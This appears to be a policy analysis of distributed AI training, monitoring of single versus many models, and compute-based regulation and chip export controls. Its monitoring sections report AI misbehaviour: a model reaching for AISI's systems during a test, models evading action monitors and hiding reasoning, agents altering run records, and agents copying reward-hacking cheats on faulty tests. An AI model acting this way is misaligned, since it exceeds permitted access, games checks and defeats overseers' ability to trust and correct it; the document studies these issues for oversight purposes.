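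Covenant-72B came out after that estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is within the range Epoch AI had given for earlier internet runs, so it didn't narrow the gap. It is also about eight times the total for INTELLECT-1, which came some 15 months earlier, so compute grew roughly 5-fold a year between the two. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but over this period internet training grew about as fast as frontier training.

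The harder problem is collecting enough chips. Epoch AI looked at two precedents:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have supported a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at its peak. That is comparable to GPT-4's generation.
- The Bitcoin network contains equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier run in 2025.

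From these, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their current growth could last three to six years. But at Epoch AI's own growth rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. Epoch AI doesn't expect internet training to reach the frontier this decade, and the shorter time strengthens that conclusion.

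### Practice data for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is much easier to split between data centres than the training described so far. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is the same work as serving users. A site needs a copy of the model and enough fast-linked chips to run it, but it doesn't need to exchange data with other sites while it writes.

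A site that generates attempts sends back little data and needs new parameters only occasionally. A copy of the model writing 128,000 tokens a second, Pope's figure for a large mixture of experts, sends back about 0.5 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. A trillion parameters at half a byte each take up 500 GB, which takes 40 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second and 13 minutes at 5. The delay matters little because developers can use attempts from a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

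Prime Intellect split the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, between machines in different places. More than 800 machines around the world wrote attempts at problems, using four times as much computation as the machines that learned from them. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, but nobody has established whether the distance between machines contributed to this.

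Writing attempts is also the part of reinforcement learning that limited memory bandwidth slows down. Epoch AI points out that writing them takes more chip time than learning from them, even though the learning involves more arithmetic. So as developers do more reinforcement learning, a growing share of the chip time in training can move to wherever there are spare chips.

### Many sites still make one model

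Every method in this section produces a single set of parameters, as Google's four-region run did, so split training is not evidence that AI is moving towards many separate models. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors. During a round, each held a slightly different version of the model for 20 minutes, and then the exchange replaced all these versions with the same new one.

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates distant sites, as Google and Meta do, and "decentralised" when a community runs it with no central coordinator. Covenant-72B is close to the second type. It may well change who gets to build models and how easily regulators can see them doing it, but it is still a single model.

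If anything, better methods for splitting training favour fewer and larger models. A developer whose sites can't work together has to train a separate model at each or leave some chips idle. Linking the sites lets the developer use all the chips in a single run that needs more power than any one site could supply. Specialised models gain much less. Training a model with 125 billion parameters takes about 2 TB of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. A dozen B200s can hold that, and one ordinary data centre can train the model alone.

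## Choosing where to monitor one model, many copies or many models

A regulator who counts data centres learns little about how many AI systems there are, because developers can train one model in several regions and run it in thousands of copies. The best place to monitor these systems depends on how many sets of parameters exist, who holds them and whether the running copies work together.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes three jobs for an overseer: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. All three depend on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

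### Six places to look

The operator of a model keeps logs of its input and output text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called the chain of thought. Researchers call the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers its internal activity. Agents send messages to one another and act on the world by running code or using websites. People can also measure a data centre's network traffic and power supply from outside.

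| What to watch | One model, one copy | Many copies of one model | Several specialised models, one firm | Models from several firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's logs | One complete log | Complete only if one firm runs every copy | Complete, but one job may be in several logs | Each firm has a part |
| Written reasoning | Operator can read all of it | Each operator can read its own copies' | Firm can read all of it | Outsiders often get a summary or nothing |
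| Internal activity | One set of tools | The same tools fit every copy | Each model needs its own tools | Each firm can read only its own models |
| Messages between agents | Text, if the agents talk | Text, unless copies pass caches | Text | Text, visible to whoever relays it |
| Actions in the world | Visible to the system affected | Visible, but hard to trace to a copy | Visible, but hard to trace to a model | Visible, but hard to trace to a firm |
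| Traffic and power | Show the size of the site | Show size, not the number of copies | Show size, not the number of models | Each site shows only its own share |

The last column is the hardest case. In May, *Beyond Training* (2026) checked what AI companies show to outside callers. OpenAI gave them a summary of the reasoning and its token count, but not the text. Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A company that builds a product from several firms' models can therefore read every message between the models, but very little of the reasoning behind those messages.

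Open-weight models have a similar problem with logs. Eleven providers were serving Kimi K2.6 in May, so its conversations were spread across at least eleven separate logs, although there was only one model to audit.

A model's actions are the only kind of evidence that doesn't depend on its owner. During one AISI test of hacking ability, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI reports no damage. An ordinary alert like this works equally well against one large model or many small ones. It is also a useful second check on monitors that read transcripts, because AISI treats the counts from those monitors as lower bounds.

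### Why traffic between experts can't be read

A mixture of experts sends data between its parts all the time, so it is tempting to think that an inspector could listen in. The data consist of lists of about 7,000 numbers. In DeepSeek-V3, each token's list goes to nine experts in every layer and comes back, at three bytes per number for the round trip:

3 bytes × 9 × 7,000 × 61 layers = 11.5 megabytes per token

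The token itself is about four bytes of text. The numbers have no agreed meaning, because the model developed its own code during training. Knowing which experts are active doesn't help much either, because most experts don't match a subject such as chemistry or law.

Two separately trained models can't use each other's lists or caches, so they normally communicate in words, which anyone relaying the messages can read. This is the main monitoring advantage of many models over one.

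Copies of one model can use each other's caches, so two agents could in principle pass caches instead of sentences. For a model like Kimi K2.6, a record of that exchange would be about 31 kilobytes of numbers per token. An overseer who relies on reading agents' messages should therefore require them to communicate in text, even when their operator has a faster channel.

Readable messages can still mislead, because an agent can work something out without writing it down. Several agents can also do something together that isn't visible in any one agent's log. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four agents that each do one step of a financial report. None can produce the report alone, so an auditor who tests them separately will conclude that no agent in the system can do financial analysis.

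### How much written reasoning still reveals

Written reasoning has been the best single source of evidence about why a model acts as it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But this monitoring works best when the model has to write to solve the problem.

AISI measures how hard a problem can be before that happens. It gives models mathematics problems to solve without written working and rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems rated at about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures,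 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

General progress seems to be making models better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do this better when their base model has lower perplexity, that is, when it predicts unseen text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. The study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and asked every frontier laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models.

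Memory bandwidth may push the same way, because a model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens is cheaper to serve. This is an inference from the cost of decoding. The incentive exists on any server limited by memory bandwidth, but there is no evidence yet that developers chose models that write less for this reason.

The link with perplexity also suggests an advantage for small specialised models. A small model usually predicts text less well than a large one, so it should need to write down more of its reasoning. If so, a team of small models would be easier to follow than one large model doing the same job. This advantage might not last, because small models are improving too.

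Models can also differ in how much control they have over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI thought this ability was unlikely to be a major risk yet, and found that it declined as models reasoned for longer. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this ability. AISI's tests are consistent with both results, since recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It isn't clear how much this matters for monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six monitoring tests and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the test.

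A monitor can also fail even when the model has to write out its reasoning, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). The paper distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave an answer. The steps a problem requires tend to appear in the written reasoning, but a motive may not. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes new research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

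*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as dependent on five conditions that must all hold. If each held 90% of the time and failures were independent, all five would hold together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real failures are probably not independent, but the calculation shows why a monitor can do well on each separate test and still miss a lot.

Models also sometimes behave differently when they are watched. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. In simulations with weak safeguards, AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at getting past a monitor that read only their actions, though it still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.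 AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend towards better evasion will reverse by itself.

### Reading internal activity

If models write less, overseers can try to read the lists of numbers inside them. The simplest tool is a probe, a short formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to detect one thing. Running a probe adds very little computation. For a list of 7,000 numbers, it takes about 14,000 operations per token, compared with some 74 billion for the arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3's active parameters.

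A probe detects only what its makers looked for, so researchers also try to translate internal activity into sentences. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity. That month, Tomašev and colleagues cautioned that tools for interpreting a model's internals still had open problems with accuracy and scale, and couldn't yet replace thorough testing of its behaviour.

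Monitoring a model by reading its internal activity is easier when there are fewer sets of parameters. One set of probes works on every copy of a model, apart from small differences in rounding, while eight specialised models need eight sets of probes, each of which needs testing. The method also requires access to the parameters. Anyone can use it on an open-weight model, but a customer who reaches a model only through an API can't, and a regulator would need the developer's help.

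### Agents that copy one another

Most audits test one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much this can miss. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

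The model gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. With nothing in the file to copy, cheating was rare in both small and large teams, at 0 of 155 agents in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256.

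An AI reviewer checked the agents' work and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated, although nearly every copy was marked as rejected. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test, so an operator should probably delete it from shared files as well as reject it.

Honest warnings worked better. With one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after one.

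Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A monitor reading a single log would see one agent taking a shortcut, but would need all the logs and a record of which agents had read whose work to see the cheating spread.

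These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Rule-breaking also spread less to new agents that received only written notes. When the notes came from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, the new agents broke the rule 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents with no such history.

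For an analyst, the most important finding may be the difference between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the experiments became more likely to cheat. So a thousand copies of one model may all share the same weakness, while a mixture of models might contain some that refuse to copy cheats. But Vaid ran the networks only on gpt-5.6-luna and did not test mixed ones. It also isn't safe to assume which model will resist copying cheats, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than a GPT model did.

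Vaid also monitored the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe fitted on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicitly told that cheating was allowed). Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive, but this kind of monitor could give a warning before the agent submits anything.

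### The case for many bounded services

Long before these experiments, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Developers build AI systems to do tasks, and developing AI also consists of tasks. If AI automates those too, the result is a growing collection of services, including services that build new ones. Such a collection could do anything a general agent could, and could improve rapidly, without any one system pursuing its own goals in the world.

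Drexler thinks this arrangement is easier to control. People can limit the information and resources a service receives without understanding how it works inside. Services from different sources can compete and check one another's work, and Drexler argues that collusion between them is easy to disrupt.

Drexler raises some of the objections himself, in a chapter on the model's "ample risks". Services could help bad actors or make it easier to build a dangerous agent. *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (Alexander, 2019) agrees that services could be safer but raises the same concern about misuse. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a writer who had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times, calls them important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. Demand is another problem, because someone who wants an AI to make money with little supervision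 will prefer a general agent to a catalogue of services, however safe the services are.

In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer caught almost every cheat, which supports Drexler's claim about mutual checks. But agents also picked up cheating from one another without any plan to collude, and making collusion difficult doesn't stop that.

Drexler says that a service can have a narrow task and broad knowledge of the world. One large model could provide hundreds of bounded services, each with its own permissions, and the operator would keep the savings from batching. Drexler's argument depends on each service having a boundary, which software can set whatever the number of models. The hardware comparison therefore doesn't test the theory, although people often read Drexler as predicting many small models.

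### General ability spread over many agents

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, start from a similar picture and worry about it more. In their "patchwork" hypothesis, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Agents would hand each task to whichever of them was best at it. They think this is plausible because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and cheaper specialists can fill the gap. (The eight-way comparison supports that only in part, since memory bandwidth gave specialists no advantage once every model had enough users.)

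A patchwork is never released as a single system, so nobody can test it at release. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to watch the whole group of agents, recording who works with whom and looking for clusters that keep working together and solve problems no member could solve alone. Overseers would also keep logs that nobody can alter, tie every agent to a legal owner, and install automatic brakes that slow or stop trading between agents when activity spikes. Logs that nobody can alter would already be useful, because OpenAI reported that its own agents had tried to change records of their runs.

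They then make the hopeful claim that a system of many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Overseers can see and regulate the transactions between agents, whereas overseeing a single model requires them to understand an opaque process inside it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several problems with this. When many agents each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to say which is responsible. They reply that company law already solves a version of this problem by holding the firm liable instead of each employee. Agents may also interact too fast for people to follow, so automated monitors would have to do most of the monitoring. Some of these should use hidden criteria so that agents can't stay just below a known limit. Safety checks cost money, which could let careless agents undercut careful ones unless customers pay more for certified agents. A market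 also needs some central authority, which powerful people or the agents themselves might capture. Tomašev and colleagues call for accountable governors but don't work out a solution.

Another objection is that using many agents just moves the opaque process inside each one. If an agent can, without writing anything, do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes, the transactions between agents may reveal little about what led to them. The claim that many agents are easier to govern is strongest for small agents that exchange text often, and weak for a few very capable ones that exchange short messages. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that copies of one base model may be better aligned with one another. That would help when the model behaves well, but Vaid's networks of identical agents show how quickly a shared weakness can spread.

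### Where to start

When one firm has one model, the most useful evidence is the firm's logs, the model's full reasoning and its parameters. An inspector can get access to all of it through one agreement with the firm. The inspector should test groups of agents as well as single ones. OpenAI already does some of this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on monitorability and on unintended communication between agents.

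With many copies of an open-weight model, no such agreement is possible after release, so the audit before release matters most. After release, overseers depend on individual providers and on the websites and systems the agents act on.

If one firm runs several specialised models, it should give every job an identifier that stays with it through every hand-off. Otherwise, the evidence will all be in the firm's logs but hard to piece together. When the models come from several firms, usually only the company that connects them can see a whole job, and whoever is monitoring may have to ask the other firms for their models' reasoning.

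Monitoring is relatively cheap because a monitor that reads a transcript does mostly prefill, which uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. Suppose an agent call has 100,000 tokens of input, 95% of it cached, and 1,750 tokens of output. At the earlier prices, with a fresh input token as one unit, the call costs 9,500 units for cached input, 5,000 for fresh input and 8,750 for output, or 23,250 in total. A monitor of the same size that reads only the 6,750 tokens of fresh input and output and writes a 50-token verdict costs 7,000 units, or 30% of the call. A monitor at an eighth of the price adds less than 4% but is more likely to miss something. Neither would detect a pattern spread over many calls unless it also re-read the earlier ones.

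### Telling training from serving

A data centre's traffic and power use can help show whether the site is training a model or serving one, but not what the model is thinking. The table compares training and serving for a trillion-parameter model at a single site.

| Sign | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per copy | About 16 TB | 0.5 TB, plus users' caches |
| Writes to memory | Every parameter, at every step | Only caches |
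| Arithmetic units | Busy for much of each step | Mostly idle in decode, busy in prefill |
| Traffic between copies | The whole gradient, at every step | None needed |
| Traffic with the outside | Little | Text to and from many users |
| Power | Rises and falls as the chips step together | Follows demand through the day |

Training changes all of a model's parameters while serving changes none, so writes to the parameters are the clearest sign of training. Only the operator, or an inspector with access to the chips, can measure them. The power pattern should be visible from outside, but operators can smooth it with batteries or filler work, and a large site may be training and serving at once.

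Total traffic between racks is a poor guide to whether they are serving or training a model. Suppose one rack does the prefill for another that completes 400 requests a second. The prefill rack has to send about 250 MB of cache for each 8,000-token prompt, or 100 GB a second. A training rack that holds one copy of the model and sends a 2 TB gradient every 20 seconds also averages 100 GB a second. The traffic patterns differ, because caches go from one rack to another whenever requests arrive, while gradients go between all the copies on a regular schedule.

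An inspector measuring traffic at the edge of the site can easily spot ordinary training split between two places, because it needs the same 100 GB a second. A serving rack exchanges only about 14 megabytes of text a second with its users, assuming four bytes a token and eight input tokens for each output token. Low-communication training is much harder to spot. With Covenant-72B's settings, a site training a trillion-parameter model would send 27 GB every 20 minutes, an average of 23 megabytes a second. Two serving racks exchange about as much, so an inspector couldn't identify the training from traffic volume alone.

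Kryś and colleagues suggest also looking at the addresses with which a site exchanges data. A site serving a model communicates with many users, while sites that train together keep exchanging similar amounts of data with the same few partners. They warn that this pattern can be hard to detect. The volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and trainers could vary the interval. An inspector would also need several cloud companies to share their records, because each has records of only its own end of the exchange.

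Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and serving, because generating practice attempts is the same work as serving. An inspector who judged only by what the chips were doing would have recorded about four-fifths of INTELLECT-2's training computation as serving. One sign of training is that the chips keep receiving new parameters, some 500 GB every few updates for a trillion-parameter model, whereas a company serving a finished model replaces them only when it releases a new version. The logs would also show one customer sending all the requests.

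## Writing compute rules that count memory as well as arithmetic

Inspectors can examine logs or chips only where a law lets them, and most laws on advanced AI apply only above some amount of computation. Whoever writes such a law must choose what to count, such as the arithmetic used to train a model, a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or links, or a cluster's total memory. One giant model, many copies of it and many specialised models use these resources in different proportions, so a limit that covers one arrangement can miss another.

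### Arithmetic used in training

The EU and California both count the operations used to train a model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. It also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million. Executive Order 14110, a federal order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, also required reports above 10²⁶ operations.

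A training run takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. The table shows how much text different models can train on before they reach the EU threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised model from the eight-way comparison | 4 billion | 417 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 52 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
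| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 trillion |

Rahman notes that tens of trillions of different tokens is more than developers have collected from the open web. The specialised model in the first row would therefore run out of new text long before it reached the threshold.

Total parameters don't appear in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold, although V3 was the better model in DeepSeek's own tests.

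Splitting a budget among several models has a similar effect. A firm that spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations on one model is at four times the EU threshold. If it divides the same amount equally among eight specialised models, each gets half the threshold and the rule covers none of them. A rule-writer could add up the operations used across a firm's models or set lower limits for sensitive fields. The lapsed federal order, for example, set a lower limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

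Lower limits affect many more honest users. A university with 300 H100s would need about 390 days at their full rated speed to do 10²⁵ operations, but only four days to do 10²³.

Training thresholds are even less informative about serving. The count stops when training ends, so it is the same whether one copy of the model is running or thousands. Serving can take much more arithmetic than training. If a provider processed 500 million tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 and cached nothing, computing with the active parameters alone would take 10²⁵ operations every three to four days.

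*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, raises a related problem. Reasoning models tend to answer better with more time to think, so a small model can gain ability while it is serving users. The author thought the vetoed bill would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models.

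A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure could be from 61 to 528, depending on investment and how many firms compete near the frontier. The projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted every fine-tuned version separately would cover far more models.

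Regulators could raise the threshold instead. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to grow 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold that kept pace would rise about a hundred-fold in three years. But training methods also become more efficient, by about 3-fold a year according to the figure Rahman uses. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the higher threshold.

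### Rating a chip by its arithmetic

Export controls apply to chips, before anyone knows which models will run on them. Their main measure is TPP, which for the H200 works out as follows:

990 trillion 16-bit operations a second × 16 bits = 15,840

The 8-bit speed gives nearly the same answer (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), because the chip does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. People often mistakenly use NVIDIA's headline speed, which assumes sparsity. That gives about 31,700, which would put the H200 above the current limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review.

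TPP is a good measure of how fast a chip can train a model or read prompts, but a poor measure of how fast it can decode. For example, the H100 has the same TPP as the H200 despite its lower memory bandwidth.

### How chip makers responded to each limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has changed what it counts several times since 2022. The table gives published figures for the NVIDIA chips involved. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

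| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 GB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 192 GB |

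From October 2022, a chip needed a US licence for export to China if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and chip-to-chip links of at least 600 GB/s. NVIDIA cut the links to 400 GB/s and sold the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the A100 and H100.

A limit on the speed of links between chips mainly affects models too large for one server, because their experts exchange data at every layer. A specialised model that fits on one chip doesn't use the links. Even for large models, the limit mostly made training more expensive rather than preventing it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s by designing the model to send less data between servers. Link limits also affect scientific supercomputers, which need fast connections for simulations unrelated to AI.

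A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link limit, so chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever their links. The rule also introduced performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below 4,800. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or more, and those a little below these levels faced a lighter procedure.

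NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the levels at which the lighter procedure starts (2,400 and 3.2). It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 120% of its memory bandwidth. Three H100s and twenty H20s have almost the same total TPP:

- three H100s have a TPP of 47,496, read 10 TB/s and hold 240 GB;
- twenty H20s have a TPP of 47,360, read 80 TB/s and hold 1,920 GB.

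The H20s therefore have eight times the bandwidth and eight times the memory. They could hold Kimi K2.6, which takes up 500 GB, with 1.4 TB left for caches, while the H100s couldn't hold the parameters. (Equal TPP doesn't mean equal price. The comparison shows what a cap on total TPP would allow, not what a buyer would get for the same money.)

A single H20 also serves one user faster than an H100, writing 57 tokens a second instead of 48 in the example of a 70-billion-parameter model. On the simplest calculation, it needs a batch of 37 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 for the H100. It reads prompts much more slowly, taking 470 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens instead of 71. A limit meant to hold back AI produced a chip well suited to running finished models, especially for operators with few users.

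In December 2024, BIS (2024) added a control on HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so the limit is around 220 GB/s, which current stacks exceed several times over. Unlike limits on finished chips, the control affects companies that design their own AI chips and need to buy memory for them. It has few side effects, because hardly anyone outside the AI industry buys HBM. But it didn't apply to memory already built into a processor, so NVIDIA could keep selling the H20.

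In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement through a notice to the company instead of a published rule, so other chip makers had no numerical limit to design around. In July, NVIDIA said that the government had promised to grant the licences.

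### The two limits of January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put memory bandwidth into a published rule for finished chips. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter ships it from the United States to users in China or Macau.

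The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,840 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow, and there is no sign that it calculated how much bandwidth would be dangerous.

Limiting both arithmetic and memory bandwidth restricts how far a designer can make up for less arithmetic by adding bandwidth, as NVIDIA did with the H20. A chip at both limits would do about 404 8-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory, close to the H200's 412.

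Exporters also have to meet several conditions:

- The United States must have enough of the product, and production for China must not take factory capacity from American customers.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau must be no more than half of the total shipped to American customers for the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
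- Buyers must screen their own customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

Applicants must also report the chip's link speed and built-in memory capacity, but the rule limits neither. The cap on quantity is based only on TPP, which matters little because bandwidth rises in proportion to TPP within a single product.

However, the definition of memory bandwidth covers HBM and graphics memory but not the SRAM inside chips such as Groq's. A Groq chip can read memory nearly 17 times as fast as an H200, but it would meet both limits because its SRAM isn't counted and its TPP is only about 6,000. This omission matters less because a large model would need well over a thousand of these chips.

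Six months before the rule, Kryś and colleagues had suggested that export controls should look at memory bandwidth, latency and the networking inside servers. They thought this would control the use of chips for large-scale training more precisely. Controlling networking makes sense because low-communication training can use slow links between sites but still needs fast ones within each site. Limiting memory bandwidth would affect serving and reinforcement learning more than ordinary training, which keeps the arithmetic units fairly busy.

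The January policy has had little practical effect so far. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in late August, seven months after the rule took effect. They had stopped by mid-November. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), interim chief executive Colette Kress said that NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of the chips, and the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. NVIDIA left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The review policy appears to remain in force.

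### Chips that customers rent from abroad

A limit on shipments doesn't stop a company from renting the same chips in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For chips bought through a foreign subsidiary, however, CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are.

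A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million total TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Sites already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

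The threshold counts only arithmetic, although BIS had included memory bandwidth in its January policy ten months earlier. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, 758 H200s or 333 B200s. The total memory bandwidth is 2.5 petabytes a second for the H100s, 3.6 for the H200s and 2.7 for the B200s, so TPP is a reasonable guide to bandwidth for mainstream chips. The large errors come from chips like the H20, which makers design to keep TPP low.

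These amounts matter more for serving than for training. The 333 B200s would fill four or five racks and could serve about 50,000 users at once, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 11,400 simultaneous users per rack for Kimi K2.6. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations on 758 H100s would take at least five months at their full 16-bit speed, and probably much longer in practice.

A rule-writer could close the gap by adding a limit on total memory bandwidth and applying the rule to any data centre that exceeds either limit. If the bandwidth limit were 2.5 petabytes a second, to match the H100s, a site would reach it with about 635 H20s, compared with more than 5,000 under an arithmetic-only limit.

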